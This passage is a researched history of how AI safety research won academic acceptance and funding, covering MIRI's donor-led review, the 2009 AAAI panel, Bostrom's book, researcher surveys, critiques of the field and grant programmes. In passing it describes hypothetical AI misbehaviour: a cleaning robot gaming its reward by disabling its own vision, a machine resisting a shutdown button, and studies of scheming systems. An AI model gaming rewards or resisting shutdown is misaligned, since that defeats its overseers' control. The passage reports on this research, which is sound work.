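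The outside professors were more independent, but each saw only a small part of the research, and some didn't know what it was for. Where a field has enough specialists, a donor can use another funder's review panel instead. Open Philanthropy did this in 2015, when it sat in on the Future of Life Institute's review of grant proposals and gave $1,186,000 so that all the strongest ones could go ahead. Donors had no such panel for a single institute working in its own branch of mathematics.

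Donors were quicker than journals. Two of the papers went online in April 2016, and by early September Open Philanthropy had collected its reviews and MIRI had announced the grant. Donors were also much more open at first. Open Philanthropy published anonymous reviews of three papers, with MIRI's replies. Journals usually keep referee reports private, and Schwarz's became public because he chose to publish it. Open Philanthropy later became less open, explaining its largest grant to MIRI in a few sentences after explaining its smallest at great length.

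The reviews improved at least one paper. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about learning to predict events when the results may arrive very late. An outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem. One step applied a rule for numbers fixed in advance to a number that depended on chance. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications on two of the reviewer's other points, and MIRI added them to the online version. The reviewer also asked why the paper didn't use a standard forecasting method, and Soares pointed to an example already in the paper in which that method fails.

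An editor can make an author fix such problems before the paper appears. Open Philanthropy could only ask MIRI to fix them or threaten to stop funding it, and it had already decided on the grant for other reasons. To its credit, MIRI corrected the paper anyway.

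## How did AI researchers and other academics receive the work?

The professors who read MIRI's papers in 2016 did so at a donor's request, but some leading AI researchers had looked into the underlying worry much earlier, on their own initiative. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI wanted the panel to sort the "myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties about AI, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

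The members talked for several months by email and phone. At the end of February 2009 they met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

### The panel's verdict

One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with fears of losing control of machines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on nearer problems that were easier to act on.

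Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, gave little of the reasoning behind this in their interim report, though they said that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. That is a reason to think dangerous machines were a long way off, but it doesn't show that such machines would be safe when they came.

The only futurist the chairs named was Ray Kurzweil, whom they cited as a believer in utopia, and they attributed the fear of catastrophe largely to popular novels and films. They didn't mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom, although Oxford University Press had published Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk the year before.

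The panel was less dismissive of research into AI risk than of the fears about it. Its members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the ways complex computer systems might behave, to avoid surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define an "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely it was. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running Stanford project back to the panel. He and his wife endowed the project, so this more respectable study of AI's future also began with a donation.

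### Early readers of the Singularity Institute

A few established researchers paid attention to the Singularity Institute. Thrun, a Stanford roboticist, spoke at its first Summit in 2006. The third edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, appeared around the end of 2009 and cited Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had never attended college, but the chapter had appeared in a book co-edited by an Oxford philosopher.

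Most of the field took less interest. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the feeling to being suspicious of someone who is trying to recruit you to a religion. Neither mentions academic degrees, and people with doctorates could also meet the suspicion Saphra describes.

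### *Superintelligence* and its reviewers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached many more people than anything the institutes had published. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. According to Ough, Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was said to consider it a "work of importance". Musk then gave FHI money, but his enthusiasm later threatened its reputation.

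Some academic reviewers were much less impressed. The philosopher John Searle, writing in the New York Review of Books in October 2014, argued that computers only manipulate symbols and have no beliefs, desires or motives, so there was no reason to fear they would want to harm anyone. This objection misses Bostrom's argument, which assumes only that a machine is very good at choosing actions that lead to a goal. A chess program can beat people without wanting, in Searle's sense, to win.

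Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised better objections in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity and that having more of it brings more power. He also thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine ethics. Davis suggested that the builders could name some admirable people, now dead, and tell the machine to do nothing those people would have seriously disapproved of. He argued that a machine clever enough to take over the world could surely work out what they would have disapproved of.

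Bostrom had already accepted that a superintelligent machine would understand what its builders meant, but he said it would still pursue whatever goal they had actually given it. Davis's proposal therefore solves the problem of describing good behaviour, but not that of making the machine follow the description. Davis was right, though, that a machine could learn a great deal about what people disapprove of without anyone specifying it, as today's language models have done from ordinary text.

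In 2016 Etzioni, the panel member, asked 193 AAAI fellows, senior researchers whom the society had honoured, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. He published the results in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat.

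Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 2045 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2500, and neither would have said whether it would be safe. Bostrom himself had not claimed that superintelligence was close.

### Russell's support

Russell mattered because a large share of AI researchers had learned the subject from his textbook. In September 2013 he gave the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in Oxford, where the philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part, as Sandberg recalls. In May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book came out in Britain, Russell joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in a newspaper article warning that creating AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. In 2016 he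 founded a centre at Berkeley to work on the problem.

He treated safety as part of the ordinary job of building AI. He liked to point out that civil engineers don't have a separate specialty for building bridges that stay up. This made it easier for computer scientists to agree with him without joining anything.

Some researchers still weren't persuaded. Andrew Ng, who had also been on the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

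### FHI goes to the AI conferences

FHI had been bringing AI researchers to Oxford since January 2011, when it held its first conference on the subject. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, gave a talk there, and people passed around an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. But most guests at such events were already curious. Sandberg writes that many AI practitioners doubted there was "any real science to AI safety". Partly in response, and partly out of interest, FHI's researchers began regularly attending AI conferences and submitting papers to be refereed by people they didn't know.

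*Trial without Error* (2017), by William Saunders, FHI's Owain Evans and two colleagues, is typical of the work done for AI researchers. Referees could check its results without having an opinion about superintelligence. A program that learns by trial and error normally has to make a terrible mistake before it can learn to avoid it. The researchers had a person watch a program learning to play Atari games and block any move that would lead to a catastrophe, as they had defined it. A second program then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. The method prevented every catastrophe in simple cases but let some through in a harder game.

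Sandberg believes FHI's conference papers helped make technical AI safety a credible field. He is not a neutral judge, and other people were publishing similar papers at the same time.

### Why "Concrete Problems" was easier to accept

The best-known example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016. Its six authors included Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy that year. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design, and it uses a cleaning robot as an example.

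"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If its builders rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It would need to judge its own work when people had little time to check it, and to try new ways of cleaning without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It would also need to notice when habits learned in an office were dangerous on a factory floor.

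The second problem has much in common with the one in MIRI's paper on the shutdown button, since in both cases a machine earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. But MIRI had imagined an ideal reasoner, while the six researchers proposed experiments a student could run that term with existing software. Solving the problems also had commercial value, because a company that sells a cleaning robot doesn't want it to break vases. A sceptic like Ng could work on any of them without changing his mind about AI risk.

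The drawback of this approach was that a researcher can make a robot stop breaking vases without learning anything about a machine more intelligent than its makers, which was the case MIRI cared about. The paper made the subject respectable partly by leaving open whether researchers needed to answer its hardest question.

### What AI researchers think of the risk

Surveys give a better picture of what ordinary AI researchers think than reviews and open letters, which come from people with strong views. FHI's Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the first sizable survey. AI Impacts, which Ough traces to work by Katja Grace, Evans and others at FHI, has run most of the later ones, so the surveyors mostly came from the community that was already worried about AI risk.

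| Survey taken | People invited | Replies | Outcome in the question | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 549 conference-goers, society members and highly cited researchers | 170 (31%) | "Extremely bad" result of human-level AI | Mean 18% |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | "Extremely bad" result, such as extinction | Median 5% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | The same | Median 5% |
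| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,052 (10%) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

In the earliest survey, the answers depended a lot on who was asked. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford gave an extremely bad outcome a 24% chance. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the 29 who replied gave it an average of 8%.

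*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of the 2,778 researchers, 1,321 answered this version. In an example of self-selection from the same article, the audience at a Harvard debate answered a closely related question before the speakers began and gave a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure.

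The latest round of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Across three versions of a question about the chance of extinction or something comparably bad, 51% of 1,489 researchers put it at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

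A 10% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias, since worried people may be more willing to answer a survey about catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a different bias, towards researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less. But even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 760 people who had recently published at leading venues thought it was at least 10%, which is far too many to call a fringe.

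The survey estimates are still guesses about something that has never happened, and they change with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the group gave an even chance of this by 2042. A separate group, asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, gave an even chance by 2098. Since two questions that seem to describe nearly the same event can produce dates 56 years apart, the survey's estimate of the chance of extinction is probably not very precise either.

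The definition of a catastrophe also matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from many fields gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But a catastrophe there could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction.

Recent polls show that the field is worried and divided. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put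 the chance at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

The intelligence explosion that the 2009 panel doubted is now a normal topic of research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether one will happen. One of the largest machine learning conferences held a workshop on self-improving AI the same year. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

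### A closed community?

As the subject gained influence, social scientists began to study the people behind it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, get career advice from the same circle, take a job at an AI company, and post research on the forums, where other students find it.

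Shazeda Ahmed began the project in 2022, when Bankman-Fried was giving the field large sums of money. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had taken his foundation's grants to avoid a term's teaching, without asking what the donor hoped to achieve. Her account is more convincing as a description than as a criticism, because most new disciplines have had their own meetings, jargon and patrons. Evidence that the field's members can't recognise when they are wrong would count against it.

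Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community "reinvent" known methods because they don't attend the established conferences or read their papers. It also reports that another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming AI systems with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. These researchers point out that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon wrote most of the scheming papers.

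The community has also developed its own credentials. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. A professional job in the field isn't enough. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They mostly said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those places, and that they were too busy. Muehlhauser had complained in 2011 of a shortage of people who could write papers.

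The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, the critic who found Bostrom's 1996 email, go much further. They group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and three related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace their ideals to eugenics. Torres, who worked on AI safety within this movement before turning against it, argues that profit alone can't explain the race to build general AI, because the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the goal from these movements. On this account, the people who warn about superintelligence and the people building it both come from the same movements.

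Hassabis's 2011 talk at FHI fits this history. Torres's further claim that almost nobody would be discussing general AI today without these ideologies is much harder to believe. Computer scientists were trying to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, long before most of these movements existed, and a machine that could do any office job would attract investors with no interest in utopia.

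The origin of an idea also does not show whether it is true. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which both papers appeared, told Hendrix that the movement's vision was "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". That will not persuade anyone who finds the argument for AI risk plausible. His co-editor, Jenna Burrell, more usefully suggested that engineers should build systems for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can test and control a system with a narrow purpose. Karnofsky had wanted something similar when he argued for tools over agents.

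These critics had trouble getting published too. Burrell and Metcalf, who collected the papers in a special issue, said several contributors had earlier failed to get theirs published, partly because reviewers found them too negative about the AI community. For the special issue, the contributors reviewed one another's work. Much like the Singularity Institute in 2011, they believed mainstream referees were prejudiced and relied on sympathetic readers, though they may have been right that the earlier reviewers were defensive.

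Some people in the community have responded by inviting criticism. When two researchers wrote that they had lost friends and mentors over a paper attacking the methods of existential risk studies, and that colleagues had feared for their funding, MacAskill apologised and offered to fund more work of that kind. The offer was generous, but it would make the critics depend on the people they were criticising. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, is already in this position, and it still published a long article on the field's insularity. FHI also paid for dissent from its own staff. In 2019 its researcher Eric Drexler argued that much work on AI safety wrongly assumed that advanced AI would be a single agent with goals.

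*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check claims that now rest on trust and reputation. The organisers of a planned journal, described in *An alignment journal coming soon*, intend to pay reviewers and publish their names. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition of the field, which covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Gebru, who works on the harms of present systems, is also a safety researcher by that definition.

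### Why did the field ignore the warnings for so long?

A lack of credentials and peer review does not seem to have been the main reason for the poor reception. FHI made claims about AI similar to the Singularity Institute's, but it had Oxford's name, staff with doctorates and dozens of journal papers. Even so, the AAAI panel included nobody from FHI, practitioners doubted that its subject was a science, and an academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

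FHI isn't a perfect comparison, because it had published little on AI by 2009 and its credentials were mostly in philosophy, which gave machine learning researchers no special reason to defer to it. The Oxford name did help FHI get a hearing, a university press for its book and famous speakers for its conferences, but it didn't make listeners agree.

Older warnings are a better test of whether standing made the difference. Norbert Wiener, one of the most famous mathematicians in America, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Both had the standing that Yudkowsky lacked, and Wiener published in one of the world's leading journals, but neither warning led to a field of research.

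*Concrete Problems* appeared online without peer review, and Olah, one of its two lead authors, had no university degree. But he worked at Google and had done machine learning research that other specialists admired. Researchers in the field didn't insist on degrees or peer review when they could see for themselves that someone did their kind of work well.

The connection with transhumanism probably did some damage, but comparing the two institutes can't show how much, because both had it. The AAAI panel's conclusions are more helpful. Its 25 members doubted that anyone would lose control of AI, but in the same year they wanted more research on verifying how it behaves. The weakness of AI at the time can't explain the difference, so they must have been reacting to how extreme the first idea sounded, or to the futurists and novelists they associated with it.

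The weakness of AI at the time seems to have been the main reason for researchers' scepticism. Selman, who co-chaired the panel, explained in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, why a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He listed several events, but the main one was that machines had finally begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of trying. He also recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Being outsiders therefore made the institutes easier to dismiss, but he didn't attribute the change to any improvement in their standing. As co-chair of a sceptical panel, he had no obvious reason to play down his colleagues' open-mindedness.

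This is only one man's account, and much else happened between 2012 and 2016. Russell spoke up, Bostrom's book sold well, Musk gave money and the technology improved. The surveys suggest that improvements in the technology could change opinion without help from any of these people. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047.

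The median estimate of the risk was still 5%, as it had been in 2016. So half of the researchers who replied in 2016 put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% or more, while very few people anywhere were working to prevent it. Disbelief can't fully explain why so few were. A researcher could take the danger seriously and still have no experiment to run, no funder and no colleagues who would count the work as proper research. Better AI systems removed the first of these obstacles by giving researchers something to test.

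Credentials affected who got the credit. Near the end of his slides, Selman recommended building safeguards into AI from the start. He called this "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name beside it, although "Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's term.

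## Did donor-funded work open the way to ordinary research funding?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Musk responded by promising $10 million, and FLI put about $6 million of it into an open competition for researchers at universities and other nonprofit institutions. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), this was the first grant programme explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

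### The competition of 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) copied the grant procedure of a science agency. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), set out a confidential review by recognised experts. Applicants had to send a summary of a few hundred words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The call also reached well beyond the readers of LessWrong, because it was carried in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large society for computer scientists.

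FLI didn't require applicants to have published on the subject, because it wanted to draw people into a new field. It also wanted projects that would otherwise go unfunded, and told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

FLI's president, Tegmark (2015), reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly a quarter of them to submit full proposals, and on 1 July it announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, compared with one in four at NSF a few years earlier. By 2015, then, many researchers were at least saying they would work on the subject if someone funded them.

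*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015) lists some of the winning projects. Three were about machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, would work on robots that explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich would work on learning systems that notice when they are failing to cope with a new situation. Veloso was a past president of AAAI, and Dietterich was its president at the time. Six years earlier, an AAAI panel had dismissed fears of losing control of AI. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein also won a grant, so MIRI's kind of research could pass a competitive review when the funder wanted the subject studied.

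The grants were small. FLI had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but on its reviewers' advice it told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. It also capped overheads at 15%, and some applicants didn't know whether they had to negotiate the cap with their universities. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had put them off, and that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning. It later calculated that many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

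Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 paid for projects that would probably not have been funded otherwise. About eight of the 37 projects had ranked below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. A year later, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Its money also came with fewer conditions than Musk's, which FLI had to spend in equal parts over three years. That rule was awkward for anyone who wanted to run a one-year project.

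The competition had ties to people who already cared about AI risk. Dewey, then at FHI, did much of the work of running it. Five applicants had been FHI employees or associates, and two proposals came on behalf of MIRI. Amodei, Open Philanthropy's adviser, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten of them advanced, and Open Philanthropy thought they probably would not have done so without him. Four of the ten eventually won grants. A science agency would have tried harder to keep its reviewers independent of the applicants' friends, but outside experts and a panel still had to approve every project, far more scrutiny than the Singularity Institute's donors had ever asked for.

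After eighteen months FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The papers show that other specialists accepted the research, but not whether it would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but in practice continued the researchers' existing work. Any open call invites such proposals, whereas an institute that chooses its own subject and then looks for donors may go on with work that nobody else finds useful.

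### Foundations, then governments

University centres came next, and foundations paid for most of them. The 2015 awards included a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Bostrom said it would study the long-term effects of AI and what governments could do about them. *Timeline of AI safety* dates Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence to the same year. In 2016 Russell founded his centre at Berkeley with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki. Unlike the Singularity Institute, a university centre can admit and supervise doctoral students.

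Public funding for AI safety research began with a program that a private donor helped pay for. In February 2023 NSF opened a competition for research on machine learning systems that are safe and resilient. The front page of the call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), carries the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to the winners. Cooper (2024) reported that NSF had awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects by June 2024. If the whole gift went into those awards, it made up nearly half of the money. But the call had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, so some of the $5 million may have gone to other projects.

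This arrangement reversed the usual relationship between donors and science agencies. Open Philanthropy supplied money for a subject it cared about, and NSF lent its reviewers, procedures and name. A computer scientist who won one of these grants could report it to a head of department as an NSF award.

Britain spent more through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body for high-risk research, which put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme was meant to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. In April 2025 nine teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, joined the programme's work on practical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

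The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched on 30 July 2025, is closer to the work that donors used to support alone. The institute wanted ways to reduce risks from "misaligned" AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It gave applicants six weeks to send a first outline and, according to its *How to apply*, planned to tell them a week later whether they could submit a full application. Grants in that round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute also offers advice from its researchers and computing time, since academics often can't afford to run experiments on large models.

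The fund opened with about $20 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest private funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and promised a second round. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK AI Security Institute lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several foundations among the other backers.

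| Programme | Date | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI competition | 2015 | About $7m | Musk, Open Philanthropy |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6m | Open Philanthropy |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–2024 | $10.9m | NSF, Open Philanthropy |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Nine teams added April 2025 | £59m | UK government |
| Alignment Project | From July 2025 | £27m | Governments, companies, foundations |
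| UK systemic safety grants | By March 2026 | About £4m | UK government |

The last row covers research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and financial markets all rely on AI. *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants* (Cummings, 2026) describes 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. The three British programmes total about £90 million, more than ten times what FLI awarded in 2015. In the United States, DARPA and NSF planned a joint forum for university AI research in the summer of 2026. Granted AI, whose blog follows research funding, expected it to offer $750,000 to $3 million per project.

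Public funding has not always been steadier than donations. ARIA dropped the machine learning part of Safeguarded AI shortly before applications closed, and explained why in an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA 2025). One of the programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the chosen team was supposed to develop, and thought ARIA would probably choose no team. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" In May 2026 ARIA changed the programme's focus to mathematical tools and cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*).

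ARIA had a good reason to stop. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, one of the agency's tests for a programme is that its goal is unlikely to be reached without ARIA's help. Karnofsky made a similar point about the Singularity Institute in 2011, predicting that progress with more limited AI would make its research obsolete. But someone who had spent weeks on an application might reasonably have preferred a donor who kept giving.

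### From the institutes to the first grants

The two institutes were connected to the 2015 competition through several people. Tallinn, who donated to the Singularity Institute, co-founded FLI, and Dewey had worked with both institutes. The winners included FHI's Owain Evans and MIRI's collaborator Christiano, who each led a project on learning human values.

It is harder to show that *Superintelligence* brought in Musk's money. He praised the book in 2014, but he had heard the warning before then, so the book probably strengthened a worry he already had. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a lunch in about 2012 at SpaceX, his rocket company, where he told Hassabis that he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought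 of that danger, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind, Hassabis's AI company. Hassabis and his co-founders knew Yudkowsky, so the idea may have originated in the Singularity Institute's circle, although Musk heard it from the head of an AI company.

The institutes' workshops also only partly explain the conference in Puerto Rico. FHI's events had brought Hassabis and Russell to Oxford in 2011 and 2013, which must have made it easier to interest AI researchers in another meeting. But a speaker in *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, remembers the conversation as "completely dysfunctional". Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom voiced their concerns, while people in the field either ignored the subject or feared that the complaints would threaten their funding. The two groups hardly talked, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. The speaker decided that the AI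 community had to join in. On this account, the institutes had raised the question but couldn't make it acceptable to the people who built AI.

The connection between the open letter and Musk's gift is much better documented. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said when he announced the $10 million. "I agree with them." He had known about the danger for years, but he paid for a research programme only after established scientists had endorsed the subject. Kumar also wrote in FLI's announcement that the researchers' agreement had moved him. FLI had reason to flatter the signatories, but Musk's own words support its account.

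The letter also affected public funding. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for wording like FLI's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the competition itself had contributed. It suspected that a DARPA programme on "explainable" AI was also connected, but had no specific evidence.

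By the time of the 2023 programme, the institutes influenced NSF mostly through Open Philanthropy. It had chosen AI risk as a priority in March 2015, partly because of its conversations with MIRI, and had hired Dewey after the competition. NSF might well have run a programme on safe machine learning without Open Philanthropy's $5 million, but it would probably have been smaller.

### Would the money have come anyway?

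Companies were already spending heavily on AI before the Puerto Rico meeting. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students published a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The three then auctioned themselves to companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, according to Metz and colleagues. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. With companies spending this much, somebody was bound to ask whether the products were reliable, and science agencies would have had to fund some of the research on that question.

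This explanation fits part of the 2015 list well. Dietterich's question about unfamiliar situations and Veloso's about explaining decisions both matter to anyone selling a driverless car. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. In its later review, it judged that eight grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway.

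Market demand is a weaker explanation for the funding of research on machines that pursue the wrong goals when they are more capable than their makers. In 2015 no product had that fault, so no customers were complaining about it. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", a question that came from the institutes.

Musk's donation also depended on both progress in AI and the institutes' work. He gave because AI researchers agreed that safety mattered, and many of them had changed their minds because machines were starting to recognize images and speech. Without that progress, FLI would have had few famous signatures on its letter. But thirty years of earlier progress had produced no such letter, and somebody had to keep raising the question, write about it and invite people to discuss it.

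Judging by the dates, the institutes most likely brought the first open funding forward by several years and made sure that some of it went to long-term risks. FLI's competition took place more than seven years before ChatGPT made AI risk a subject for ministers. NSF posted its call only about three months after ChatGPT came out, and a joint programme with a private foundation probably takes longer than that to arrange. The institutes had much less to do with the size of the programmes after 2023. The large British funds came when governments could see capable AI for themselves and would surely have spent something on its safety anyway. Those later programmes could, however, recruit researchers whose training earlier donors had paid for.

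### Did the institutes also speed up AI?

Some critics accept that the institutes helped to create the field but argue that they also helped to create the danger. Their best example is DeepMind. In 2010, Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money to build a machine that could do anything a human brain can do, and few investors were interested in AI. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, then the Singularity Institute's largest donor. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor. This was about nine times what Thiel gave the institute in roughly the same year.

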